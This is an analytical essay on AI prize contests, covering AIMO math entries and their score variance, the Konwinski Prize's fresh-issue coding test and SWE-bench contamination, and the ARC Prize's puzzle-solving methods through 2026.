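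NVIDIA's team received about $262,000 for its winning entry in the 2025 round. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained its model on 2.2 million solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model too large for the contest's hardware. The team then trained the model briefly on 15,000 solutions that used code, and took a weighted average of its parameters from before and after this second stage. On the team's own test of 256 problems, with each answer chosen by a vote among 16 attempts, the version that reasoned only in words scored 62.9%, the version that used code 66.8% and the average of the two 69.1%. The averaged model's solutions were also about a fifth shorter than those of the version that used code, which left time for more attempts.

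The third round opened in late 2025 and attracted over 4,000 teams. It kept the five-hour limit but let programs use an H100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, so entrants could run much larger models. *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025), a thread on the Lean proof-checking community's chat forum, shows that the best public score had reached 38 out of 50 by 1 December. It lists prizes of about $270,000 for first place and $1,589,248 for reaching 47.

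*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) gives 46 as the top leaderboard score in April 2026. The winner's final score may differ, given the reshuffle that Nakago describes, but the prize for reaching 47 went unclaimed. Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* puts the year's prize money at $2.2 million, which would leave about $600,000 after subtracting the unclaimed prize. *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers*, an event notice from the Japanese research institute NII, nevertheless says that the contest "awarded over $2.5M in prizes". That figure may include money that was offered but not awarded.

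### One entry, step by step

Nitarach's own entry scored 42 at best. It is useful to study because it involved no training at all, and because Nitarach ran it many times and published the failed attempts to improve it. It works as follows:

1. The program loads gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which takes up about 75 GB of the chip's 80 GB. The model has 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion of them for each piece of text it writes, which makes it fast for its size.
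2. It reserves 15 minutes for starting up and possible delays, then divides the remaining time equally among the remaining problems. At first, each problem gets 342 seconds. If the first ten take only 100 seconds each, the other forty get about 402 seconds each.
3. It makes eight attempts at the problem at once. All eight have the same instructions, but the model chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts take different routes. Each can also run Python code and use the results.
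4. If four attempts agree on an answer greater than 1, the program cancels the others and moves on. Otherwise it holds a vote.

Votes count for more when the model was confident. The program measures the model's uncertainty about its next word, called entropy, and gives each attempt a weight of

1 + 1/(entropy + 0.1)

Suppose three attempts produce the answer 120 with an entropy of 0.9, and two produce 336 with an entropy of 0.2. The first three get a weight of 2 each, or 6 in total. The other two get about 4.3 each, or 8.7 in total, so the program submits 336 even though fewer attempts produced it.

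### A better prompt or a better model?

Like the blending in the Netflix Prize, voting helps most when attempts make different mistakes. Nitarach gives the standard formula for the effective number of independent votes,

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of attempts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

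Nitarach therefore tried to make the attempts less alike by giving the model different instructions for different attempts. These were to start with small cases, to work backwards from the constraints, or to identify the type of problem first. The table shows these experiments and others that changed the model or the amount of randomness.

| Model and change | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, unchanged | 21 runs, from 34 to 42 | 39.3 |
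| Three of the eight attempts get new instructions | 40 | 40 |
| Five of the eight get new instructions | 40 | 40 |
| Two attempts with each of four prompts | 38 | 38 |
| All eight write code first | 41, 38, 34 | 37.7 |
| Less randomness | 38, 40 | 39 |
| gpt-oss-20b, eight attempts | 35, 28, 30 | 31.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 32 attempts | 26 | 26 |

Switching to gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family, lowered the score by about eight points. Nitarach estimates that changing the prompts moved the score by about two points either way. Extra attempts did not make up the difference for the smaller model, because 32 attempts had to share the same computing power and each became less accurate.

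The eight-point gap is convincing, even though the smaller model's three scores vary a lot. The prompt results are much less precise. Nitarach concludes that more diversity steadily lowers the score, but the evidence is single runs that scored 40, 40 and 38, all within the unchanged program's range of 34 to 42. A single run can be misleading, as with the code-first prompt, which looked like an improvement when its first run scored 41 but then scored 38 and 34.

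The 15 runs of gpt-oss-120b with different prompts, randomness or number of attempts averaged 37.9, which is 1.4 points below the unchanged program. Nitarach therefore probably did not miss a large, easy gain, although a particular prompt could still add a point.

Nitarach's explanation for the failure is that the attempts' errors were already uncorrelated, so different prompts had nothing to fix. The evidence is 19 estimates of ρ, all negative. But each estimate comes from a single problem. If v of the N attempts were right and p = v/N, the formula is

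[v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

which simplifies to −1/(N − 1) for every possible v. It gives −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three, whatever the model did, and those are the values in the paper. The estimates therefore contain no information about correlation. The experiments still show that these prompts didn't help much, but not why.

### How much of a score is luck?

The 21 unchanged runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a run has a 5.6% chance of reaching 42, and the chance that at least one of 42 runs does so is

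1 − (1 − 0.056)⁴² ≈ 0.91

Nitarach used all 42 available submissions, so a best score of 42 is about what to expect from an average of 39.3. Accounting for whole-number scores raises the chance to nearly 99%.

That luck does not carry over to the private leaderboard. If two submissions count there and the private problems are equally hard, the same program has only about an 11% chance of reaching 42. Even in 42 runs, its chance of reaching 47 would be well below one in a thousand.

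All of this variation comes from running one program on the same problems. Random word choices, the order of the problems and competition for shared hardware can change the score. Having only 50 problems adds a separate error, because the program might score higher or lower on another 50 of the same kind.

The 21 runs make it possible to estimate the size of both. The program solves about 78.6% of the problems on average. If its results on different problems are independent, the variance of a single run on a fresh set of 50 is

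50 × 0.786 × 0.214 ≈ 8.4

Run-to-run noise accounts for 1.7², or about 2.9, of the variance. The remaining 5.5, a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, comes from the choice of problems, which therefore matters more than the noise between runs.

More runs reduce only the run-to-run error. After 21 runs, Nitarach knows the program's average score on these 50 problems with a standard error of 0.4 points. But its average on sets of 50 similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 44. Halving the error from the choice of problems would take about 200 problems instead of 50.

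Some of this error cancels out in a ranking, because an unusually hard set of problems lowers everyone's score, but a set with a lot of geometry still favours programs that are good at geometry. Run-to-run noise doesn't cancel at all. Two identical programs as noisy as Nitarach's would finish three or more points apart about 30% of the time. So although a lead of one or two points can decide who gets the money, it is very weak evidence that the winner has the better program.

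Noise also makes it harder to improve an entry during the contest. Near the end of the second round, NVIDIA's team had a model that did much better in its own tests, but it never got a high leaderboard score with it. With one submission a day and 50 problems in random order, the team struggled to tell whether a change had helped. The new model also had a real fault, which the team found too late: its solutions were about 10% longer, which used up time that the program needed for hard problems.

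Organisers could reduce the run-to-run noise by running the leading entries more than once. To compare two programs with a standard error of half a point, they would need about 23 runs of each. For ten finalists, that would take about 1,150 hours on a single H100, a small expense for a contest with $2.2 million in prizes.

### When the right answer loses the vote

Even without luck, voting misses some problems that the model solves in at least one attempt. Nitarach cites an analysis by the contest's hosts, who gave gpt-oss-120b many attempts at each private problem. At least one answer was right on about 45.5 of the 50 problems with 20 attempts, and on about 49 with 100.

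A contest entry can't use these scores because it can't identify the correct attempt. Extra votes lower the chance of a correct result if the model's most common answer is wrong. For example, if the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, enough votes reduce the chance of being right from 30% to almost zero. Nakago calls such problems "easy to guess, hard to verify" and blames this gap for the failure to reach 47.

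The size of the loss is uncertain. Nitarach describes a gap of six points between the best run and the hosts' figure for 20 attempts, but those scores, 45.5 and 42, differ by only 3.5. The gap from the average run is about six. Both comparisons are also between eight attempts on the public problems and 20 on the private ones.

Entrants have tried to improve on voting as a way to choose answers. NVIDIA's team trained its models to read summaries of several solutions side by side and pick the best, a method called GenSelect. For a later version of its 14-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on one set of contest problems from 70.9% with voting alone to 72.4%. Nitarach's history of the prize credits GenSelect with the 2025 win, but Moshkov and colleagues left it out of the winning entry because of the time limit. In the third round, some teams had the model combine several solutions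 into an improved one, and others let parallel attempts share the results of their code.

Nakago's team at Sakana AI, a Japanese company, found it easy to improve a model with about 20 billion parameters. Improving one with more than 100 billion was very hard with the mathematics datasets then available, so the team used stronger open models to write new solutions.

### An open system wins IMO gold

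Requiring proofs prevents a system from getting full marks with a lucky answer, but someone has to judge the proofs. At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, companies could submit their systems' proofs to the organisers for marking. GMA Network reports that the companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to respond within a set time. Xiaohongshu, one of the Chinese companies that took part, said the rules banned human help during the test.

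NVIDIA entered a system built on Nemotron 3 Ultra, its own open-weight model with 550 billion parameters. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42. The gold boundary was 29, as the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) confirms. The system got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

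The system used three versions of the model: the public release and two that the team had trained further on proofs. For each problem, the three versions wrote a total of 384 proofs, and the two specialised versions then judged every proof eight times each. The search ended once a proof was judged complete and correct all 16 times. Otherwise, the system selected up to 16 of the best proofs, gave them back to the models with the criticisms and asked for 192 revisions. It could repeat this for up to eight rounds. Finally, all three versions gave the best remaining proofs marks out of seven, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average.

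The team also found that a second version of the model solved problems that the first could not, while doubling the attempts by one version helped little. This fits Nitarach's finding that the choice of model matters more than the number of attempts.

The IMO system used about 4,800 GPU-hours, each an hour of work by a single chip. It had found all six submitted proofs after 1,464 GPU-hours and spent the rest finishing searches already under way. An AIMO entry in the third round gets five GPU-hours for 50 problems. The IMO system used about 8,000 times as many GPU-hours per problem, on newer and faster chips.

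These checks still missed serious mistakes. The system's internal judges and a separate panel of models that the team used afterwards both estimated its total at about 32 points. Both overmarked the two proofs that received only one point each from the human graders. The two-point error was larger than the one-point margin by which the system cleared the gold boundary.

The same caution applies to a much cheaper result. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, another open-weight model, also scored 30 on the 2026 problems. Cline, which makes AI coding software, ran the test itself after the contest and had the proofs graded blind, but not by official IMO graders. The result makes it plausible that gold no longer requires thousands of GPU-hours, but it is weaker evidence than NVIDIA's official score, especially since it has the same one-point margin.

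### The unpaid $5 million

Google and OpenAI had reached gold-medal level in 2025 with closed models, which the grand prize was not meant to reward. NVIDIA's system is much closer to what XTX Markets wanted. The team released the two specialised versions, their training data, the code and the submitted proofs, so anyone with enough hardware can try to repeat the result.

XTX Markets appears not to have paid the $5 million grand prize. Its website still described the prize as a future goal in 2025, and no winner has been publicly announced since. The AIMO Prize's terms, published in 2024, require an approved contest but do not say which contests qualify, so gold at the IMO may not be enough.

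In June 2026 the AIMO Prize (2026) launched another contest, with six IMO-style problems and experts to grade the proofs. Entrants may build only on the fully open model families OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus. Their developers publish the training data as well as the parameters, so outsiders can search that data for a contest problem, which they cannot do for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

The new contest is closer to the IMO than the earlier rounds were, but it has six problems instead of 50. Marking each proof out of seven recovers some of the information lost by having fewer problems, because it distinguishes a nearly complete proof from a useless one. However, one problem that suits an entrant unusually well can still add seven points to a score out of 42.

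## The Konwinski Prize: software issues written after entries close

The AIMO Prize relies on mathematicians to write problems that no model has seen, while the Konwinski Prize uses software issues written after entries close. Programmers constantly report and fix faults in public software, so after three months the organiser has test questions that did not exist when the entrants finished their programs.

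### Fixing bugs as a test

Much of the world's open-source software is on GitHub, a site where anyone can read a project's code and report a problem by opening an "issue". A programmer who fixes the problem submits the changes to the code as a "patch", often with tests that check whether the problem is gone.

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in October 2023, turns these records into questions. The AI program receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own patch. The scoring software then runs two groups of tests. The first group, which failed before the human fix and passed afterwards, checks whether the patch solves the problem. The second group, which passed both before and after, checks that the patch has not broken anything else. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer benchmark of the same kind, in which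 the median issue has one test in the first group and 1,865 in the second.

Andy Konwinski loved SWE-bench but did not trust its scores. In *Why I built the Konwinski Prize* (2024), he points out that SWE-bench publishes its questions, so entrants can train on them. Hiding the questions would not help much, because the issues and their fixes would still be on GitHub, and most language models learn from large amounts of GitHub code.

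OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* later supported this suspicion. Some of the tests require details that the issue never mentions, such as the name of a new function. A model trained on the original fix can supply the name, while an equally good programmer who hasn't seen the fix will fail. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had been trained on, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

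### Entries first, questions later

Konwinski worked with SWE-bench's creators and Kaggle on the design. The first round went as follows:

1. Teams submitted their programs to Kaggle by 12 March 2025. Konwinski (2025), in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, counts 616 teams.
2. After that date, nobody could submit or change an entry.
3. The organisers collected new GitHub issues, using an adapted version of SWE-bench's method.
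4. They ran the frozen programs on these issues, and Konwinski announced the winner on 24 July.

Using issues written after entries close protects against contamination better than secrecy does, because no one can leak a question that does not exist yet. An entrant could still find some bugs before the deadline, train a model on the fixes, and report the bugs afterwards in the hope that the organisers would pick them, but this would be unlikely to work with so many projects to choose from.

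Entrants could use only open-source code and open-weight models. Their programs ran offline on four L4 chips, as NVIDIA's AIMO entry did, and had only minutes for each issue.

Konwinski promised $1 million of his own money to the first team to reach 90%, a threshold between the ARC Prize's 85% and the AIMO Prize's 94%. The best entry would get at least $50,000 whatever its score (Albergotti 2024, *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems*).

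### When to leave a bug alone

SWE-bench treats a wrong patch and a missing one alike, so a program might as well always try. The Konwinski Prize let programs skip issues and penalised wrong patches. A correct patch earned a point, a wrong one lost a point, and a skipped issue made practically no difference:

score = (correct patches − wrong patches) / number of issues

Consider three programs facing 120 issues:

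| Program | Correct | Wrong | Skipped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries everything | 24 | 96 | 0 | −60% |
| Submits only its safest patches | 9 | 3 | 108 | 5% |
| Skips everything | 0 | 0 | 120 | about 0% |

The first program fixes the most bugs but comes last. If a patch has a probability p of being right, submitting it adds p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, to the expected number of points. That is positive only if p is above one half, so a program needs to judge its own patches as well as write them. Rewarding that judgment is sensible, since someone has to read every wrong patch sent to a real project. The penalty for wrong patches also makes a score of 90% harder to reach. A program that tried all 120 issues would need 114 correct patches, because the six wrong ones would cancel six correct ones.

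The winner, a Brazilian engineer named Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, fell far short of that. ITC.ua's *The winner of the world's first vibecoding tournament solved only 7.5%* quotes Konwinski's announcement that his program correctly closed 9 of the 120 issues and won $50,000. The widely reported 7.5% is therefore the share of issues solved, before any deduction for wrong patches.

### Did the result expose contamination?

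A week before the announcement, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench issues checked by hand, was 75.2%, according to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025). Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* reported that "top AI models" had solved just 7.5% of the prize's tasks. The gap does not necessarily mean that models fix old bugs by remembering the answers and fail on new ones.

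The top models were not in the contest. The two scores come from tests that differed in how new the issues were, the size of the models, the computing power available and the penalty for mistakes. Any of these differences could have lowered the contest score.

Two research groups have tested some of these factors separately. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) ran a range of models five times each, with the same simple agent, on both SWE-bench Verified and issues from March and April 2025. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison, with newer issues dating from January 2024 to April 2025. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best coding models, with a more elaborate agent, OpenHands.

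| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Newer issues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.2% | 19.25% | 2.2 |

The models in the first two rows are the most relevant to the prize because both were available before the deadline and would fit on four L4 chips if their parameters were stored at eight bits each. They solved 9.3% and 11.2% of issues from roughly the same period as the prize's, with no penalty to encourage caution. Rocha de Andrade's 7.5% is close to what people should have expected from a model of that size. Neither model reached 20% even on the old, possibly contaminated issues.

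The gap between 75.2% and 7.5% is a factor of ten. In these experiments, switching to newer issues accounts for a factor of at most 2.2, which would leave a factor of about 4.5 for everything else. The choice of model could explain much of that remainder. On the same March and April issues, with the same agent, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 26.7%, nearly three times as many as Qwen2.5-72B.

Scores also depend on computing power. According to SWE-rebench's leaderboard site, gpt-oss-120b, the model behind Nitarach's AIMO entry, nearly doubled its score when it did more reasoning before acting. Entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard could also make many attempts at an issue and choose among the results. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is one reason the best entries at the time scored above 60% on SWE-bench Verified, while their own run of Claude got 43.2%.

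These factors come from different models, so multiplying them would give only a rough answer. None of the experiments measured the penalty, whose effect depends on how many correct patches a program discards for low confidence. But model size and computing power probably mattered more than the freshness of the issues.

### How much of the drop is memory?

Even the factor of 2.2 can't be attributed to contamination alone, because the older issues may be easier. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers reviewed the benchmark's questions, with three people checking each for a clear description and fair tests. The newer benchmarks filter their issues automatically. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to imitate the human reviewers, but it judged whether an issue was clear with 79% accuracy, no better than always giving the more common answer. They acknowledge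 that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the description alone.

Zhang and colleagues split their 1,319 issues by project to look for overfitting. Claude solved 22.96% of the 216 issues from projects that also appear in SWE-bench, but only 18.89% of the rest, although the other projects were smaller and should have been easier. They take this as evidence that agents have adapted to SWE-bench's projects. The evidence is weak, because with so few issues a difference of four percentage points is only about 1.3 standard errors.

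The gap between that 22.96% and Claude's 43.2% on SWE-bench Verified is more striking. If Claude's main advantage were familiarity with the projects, it should have kept most of that advantage on new issues from them. It may instead have remembered particular fixes, or the hand-checked issues in SWE-bench Verified may have been easier. The mix of projects also differs. The programmer Simon Willison notes that 231 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, a tool for building websites, while Zhang and colleagues' collection has no Django issues.

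If models had memorized whatever was online when they were trained, Claude should also have done better on issues from early 2024 than on those from early 2025, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear trend. SWE-bench itself could still be contaminated, because its questions had been well known for over a year and may have appeared in training data many times.

OpenAI's finding is good evidence that contamination raised some scores, but the prize result adds little to it. A much better test would be to run Rocha de Andrade's program on SWE-bench Verified with the same chips, time limit and penalty. If it solved 10% of those older issues, contamination would explain very little of the gap in scores, but if it solved 40%, Konwinski's suspicion would look right.

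### The cost of waiting

Konwinski had planned to announce the first winners on 11 June, three months after entries closed, but it took more than four months. Some delay is unavoidable because a new issue becomes a usable question only after a programmer has fixed it and written tests, and the organisers have got the project's software running. Badertdinov and colleagues began with about 450,000 proposed fixes and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than 5%. At that rate, 120 questions would require about 2,500 proposed fixes.

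Because of the wait, the test will also tend to contain issues that people could fix quickly. A fault that takes programmers a year to fix can't appear in a set collected over three months.

The frozen programs could not use models released after the deadline. One such model, Qwen3-32B, came out in April 2025 and solved 13.7% of Badertdinov and colleagues' March and April issues. It beat Qwen2.5-72B with fewer than half as many parameters. By the time Konwinski announced the result, entrants would no longer have chosen the models behind it.

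A set of 120 issues is also small. Nine successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 4% to 14%, so the contest could not reliably separate entries that were a few percentage points apart. Even 500 issues may be too few for close contests. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) argues that the SWE-bench leaderboard can no longer rank its top entries.

Difficulty can also change from one round to the next. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Claude solved 48% of issues whose human fix changed fewer than five lines in a single file. It solved fewer than 10% when the fix involved at least three files or more than a hundred lines, and none when it involved seven or more files. A program that solves 48% of easy issues and 8% of hard ones would score 28% on a set with equal numbers of each, but 18% if only a quarter were easy. An organiser could correct for this by running the previous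 winning program on each new set, which is easy when its code and model are public.

Nobody appears to have won the Konwinski Prize's $1 million, and there is no public sign that a second round took place. Konwinski wrote in March 2025 that his team was already working on the next phase, but as of July 2026 his website listed no later post about the prize. The terms of use of Laude, which runs the prize, still mentioned the competition's rules in May 2026, so the prize may be dormant rather than officially over.

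SWE-bench Verified has become too easy to be useful. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives a top score of 97% in September 2026 and lists the benchmark as archived. SWE-rebench continues to collect fresh issues, publishes new sets regularly, and marks any result where an issue is older than the model. Because each set is new, SWE-rebench can test closed models too.

Its results show that AI models were soon solving many new bugs. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% of 57 fresh tasks, while Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open-weight model, solved 54.4%. It also reports that the same two models had scored 51.7% and 40.0% a month earlier. According to the website AI Productivity, SWE-rebench had removed its limit of 80 steps per task and changed the instructions, so the rise may reflect the new conditions, an easier set of bugs, or both.

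## The ARC Prize, from 2024 to the first grand prize in 2026

François Chollet, an AI researcher, wanted a test that nobody could prepare for by training a model on similar problems. A new software bug would not be such a test, because the millions of old bug reports in a model's training data probably include similar ones. In 2019 he defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn new skills efficiently and to solve problems that a system's makers did not design or train it for. To measure progress towards it, he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that each follow a different rule.

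The ARC Prize has used three versions of this test. ARC-AGI-1 is the original set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles in the same format, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of games. On 4 December 2026 the organisers announced that entries had scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-2. No winner had come near that score in the previous two contests.

### One puzzle, two guesses

An ARC puzzle has a few pairs of example grids, typically three. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, which programs receive as digits. In this small invented puzzle, 0 is an empty cell:

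```
             Input      Output

Example 1    2 0 0      0 0 0
             0 0 0      0 0 0
             0 0 0      2 0 0

Example 2    0 0 0      0 0 0
             0 3 0      0 0 0
             0 0 4      0 3 4

Test         5 0 0
             0 0 6        ?
             5 0 0
```

Turning the grid upside down would explain the first example but not the second, where the 4 stays in place. Letting every coloured cell fall to the bottom explains both. In the test grid, the 6 therefore drops one row. The two 5s are harder because they share a column. If they are solid, the upper one lands on the lower one, and the answer is:

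```
0 0 0
5 0 0
5 0 6
```

But both examples also fit a rule that moves every cell to the bottom row, whatever is already there, which would merge the 5s into one. Most people would stack the 5s because they expect objects to be solid. Chollet calls this sort of understanding Core Knowledge. It covers objects, simple geometry and small whole numbers, and children typically acquire it before they are four. The puzzles require no language and no facts about the world.

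A program may submit two answers for each test grid, and it scores if either is exactly right. Here it could submit both the stacked and the merged version. An answer with 899 of 900 cells correct earns no credit.

For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers wrote three sets of 120 test puzzles. Entrants can download the first set to check their own systems. Scores on the second, semi-private set appear on the public leaderboard, and scores on the third decide the prizes. Entrants can also train on easier public puzzles. ARC Prize counts 400 of these, while the community guide *Navigating ARC-AGI* gives about 1,000.

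The organisers also tested each puzzle on two to ten members of the public and kept only the puzzles that at least two people solved. This is why charts of ARC results often show human performance as 100%, but that figure describes a group of people. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the test, reports that the average person solves 76% of ARC-AGI-1 and 60% of ARC-AGI-2, so a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2 is well above the human average.

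| Year | Puzzles | Winner | Private score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Icecuber | 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | The ARChitects | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC | 24.03% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Yi-Chia Chen | 91.25% |

### 2024: training during the test

The first row of the table comes from a Kaggle contest held before the ARC Prize existed. The winning entry searched for a program that would turn each input into its output. Over the next four years, developers made language models far larger, but this did little to raise ARC scores. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version of the test, reports that the models grew more than 10,000-fold and that the best score in early 2024 was about 34%.

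Entrants in the first ARC Prize raised that by nearly 20 points in a few months. A team called the ARChitects won with 53.5%. MindsAI scored 55.5% but could not win because it did not release its code.

The ARChitects used test-time training. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once its developer has finished training it. In test-time training, the program continues to adjust them during the test, using the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve. In outline:

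1. The program sets aside one example pair and treats it as a practice question, with the other pairs as its examples. It does this for each pair in turn.
2. It makes more practice questions by rotating and reflecting the whole puzzle, which gives eight versions, and by swapping colours.
3. It trains the model briefly on all of them.
4. The adjusted model answers the real question.

A puzzle with three examples provides 3 × 8 = 24 practice questions, and changing the colours produces more. The model specialises in one rule, which it needs for only a few minutes. This training is legitimate because the program learns from material that a human solver would also study and never trains on the hidden answer.

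The gains did not carry over to the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The ARChitects' system, the best open system of 2024, scored 56.0% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 and 2.5% on that of ARC-AGI-2. The organisers generally treat any score below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise, so the 2.5% was effectively zero.

### 2025: invented puzzles and refinement loops

ARC-AGI-2 is harder partly because its rules combine more steps. If a program can choose among 100 operations, such as rotating a shape or filling a hole, there are 10,000 possible two-step rules but 100 million four-step ones. *The ARC of Progress* identifies this growth as one of the main obstacles for current methods.

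The 2025 contest attracted 1,455 teams, almost the same number as in 2024. The winner, NVARC, solved 24.03% of the private puzzles for about $0.20 each and received $25,000. The team started from the ARChitects' winning system, which had to be made public under the contest rules, and trained it on many artificial puzzles.

Such puzzles can be easy to make. Someone who has written a program that makes cells fall can run it on a thousand random grids and get a thousand correct answers. Combining it with a program that changes colours gives a new rule. By the time of the contest, the model has been trained on many more rules than the public puzzles contain.

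The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, using a new model that fills in hidden cells and revises its own answer. Their 2024 model had written out each grid in order. The team also compared candidate answers from several perspectives, because the right answer should still look right after the puzzle is rotated. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 when the puzzle is upright but 0.1 when it is on its side, and gives answer B 0.4 both times. Multiplying gives 0.06 for A and 0.16 for B, so B is the better choice.

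MindsAI was third with 12.64%. The next two teams scored 6.67% and 6.53%, a difference of less than one puzzle.

In its report on the year, ARC Prize calls many of these methods "refinement loops". A refinement loop repeatedly improves a program or model for one puzzle, guided by feedback. Test-time training is an example, because it improves the model's parameters. Other loops improve a written program, as in two of the year's award-winning papers. Berman's system wrote its rules in ordinary English, while Pang's wrote them in Python and saved useful pieces for later puzzles.

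On the puzzle above, the model in such a loop might first propose turning the grid upside down. Running that rule on both examples would show that the 3 and 4 in the second end up in the wrong places. Given this result, the model might propose letting the cells fall.

ARC entrants have an advantage over entrants in the AIMO Prize because their programs can discard any rule that fails on the examples. AIMO programs often produced the right answer but could not identify it. Some wrong rules still pass the ARC check, such as merging the two 5s, but it removes many wrong answers.

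Refinement can be expensive. The company Poetiq built a refinement loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that raised the model's score from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

Some of the systems that used loops were very small. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters, keeps a draft answer and a set of internal notes and improves both up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Its creator, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won $50,000 for the best paper, twice what NVARC got for the best score. CompressARC has 76,000 parameters and starts each puzzle with no training. It spends about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card looking for the shortest description of that puzzle, which is the Hutter Prize's idea on a very small scale. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

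### 2026: four teams pass 85%

The final ARC-AGI-2 contest ran from March to November 2026. Faisal reports that it and the new ARC-AGI-3 contest together drew 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries. Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with a score of 91.25%. Tufa Labs came second, and two more teams passed 85%.

With 120 puzzles, a score of 85% requires 102 correct answers, and Chen's score is equivalent to about 110. A system that solves 82% of such puzzles on average would still reach 102 about one time in five, so a team that only just passed may have been lucky. Chen's result is less likely to be due to luck, because it is compatible with a true success rate of about 85% to 95%, allowing for the choice of puzzles.

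The four teams shared a bonus of $150,000. A version of ARC Prize's rules from before the contest opened had set the bonus at $200,000, but the later rules moved $50,000 of it to other prizes and left the total at $700,000. Under both versions, the bonus was to go to the first eligible solution, so the organisers seem to have been more generous than the rules required.

EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, by then the $275,000 award for the best written account. With $75,000 for first place and an equal share of the bonus, Chen's winnings come to $387,500. Faisal puts the total at roughly $450,000, including awards for papers.

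Better versions of the 2025 methods do not seem to explain the rise from 24% to 91%. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to fit the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles at $0.000035 each, and combined with NVARC's system it reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Both are impressive for their size but fall more than 49 points short of the grand prize threshold.

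### Inside a coding agent

Frieder's *No Silver Bullets* describes an entry that scored above 85% on the public leaderboard, at 87.22%. The entry runs its coding agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but uses the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

On ARC-AGI-2, several agents work separately on the same puzzle, so one agent's early mistake can't mislead the others. Each writes a program that should turn the inputs into the outputs and tests it on the examples. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers. This is another refinement loop, with a much stronger model doing the refining.

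Much of the work went into making the model fit in memory. Its 176 billion parameters would normally take up 352 GB, but the contest's four L4 chips have 96 GB between them. Frieder deleted some of the model's "experts", sub-networks of which only a few run at a time, and stored others at three bits per parameter. Storing every parameter at three bits would reduce the model to 66 GB even with nothing deleted. Frieder then trained the smaller model to imitate the original.

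The remaining memory has to hold the working history of several agents running at once, so Frieder moved part of that history to the computer's ordinary memory. Coding agents also pause constantly to run programs. A standard system may have to process the whole conversation again after each pause, but Frieder's version resumes where it left off. As in NVIDIA's AIMO entry, a small model drafts text for the large one to check. Frieder trained the small model on records of the agents' own work.

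All this saved time, which was scarce. Case and Danger count 240 hidden puzzles in a Kaggle run, 120 for each leaderboard, so the twelve-hour limit allowed an average of three minutes per puzzle.

Frieder also used the recorded runs for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that worked. Only one of the two selected submissions in each contest used the resulting parameters.

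Frieder concludes that the result came from many complementary choices rather than any single component. That may be true of everything built around the model, but the model could still matter more, as it did in Nitarach's AIMO experiments. Entrants in 2025 had weaker open-weight models to build on. Running Frieder's software with one of them would show how much of the rise from 24% came from the contest and how much from Qwen's developers.

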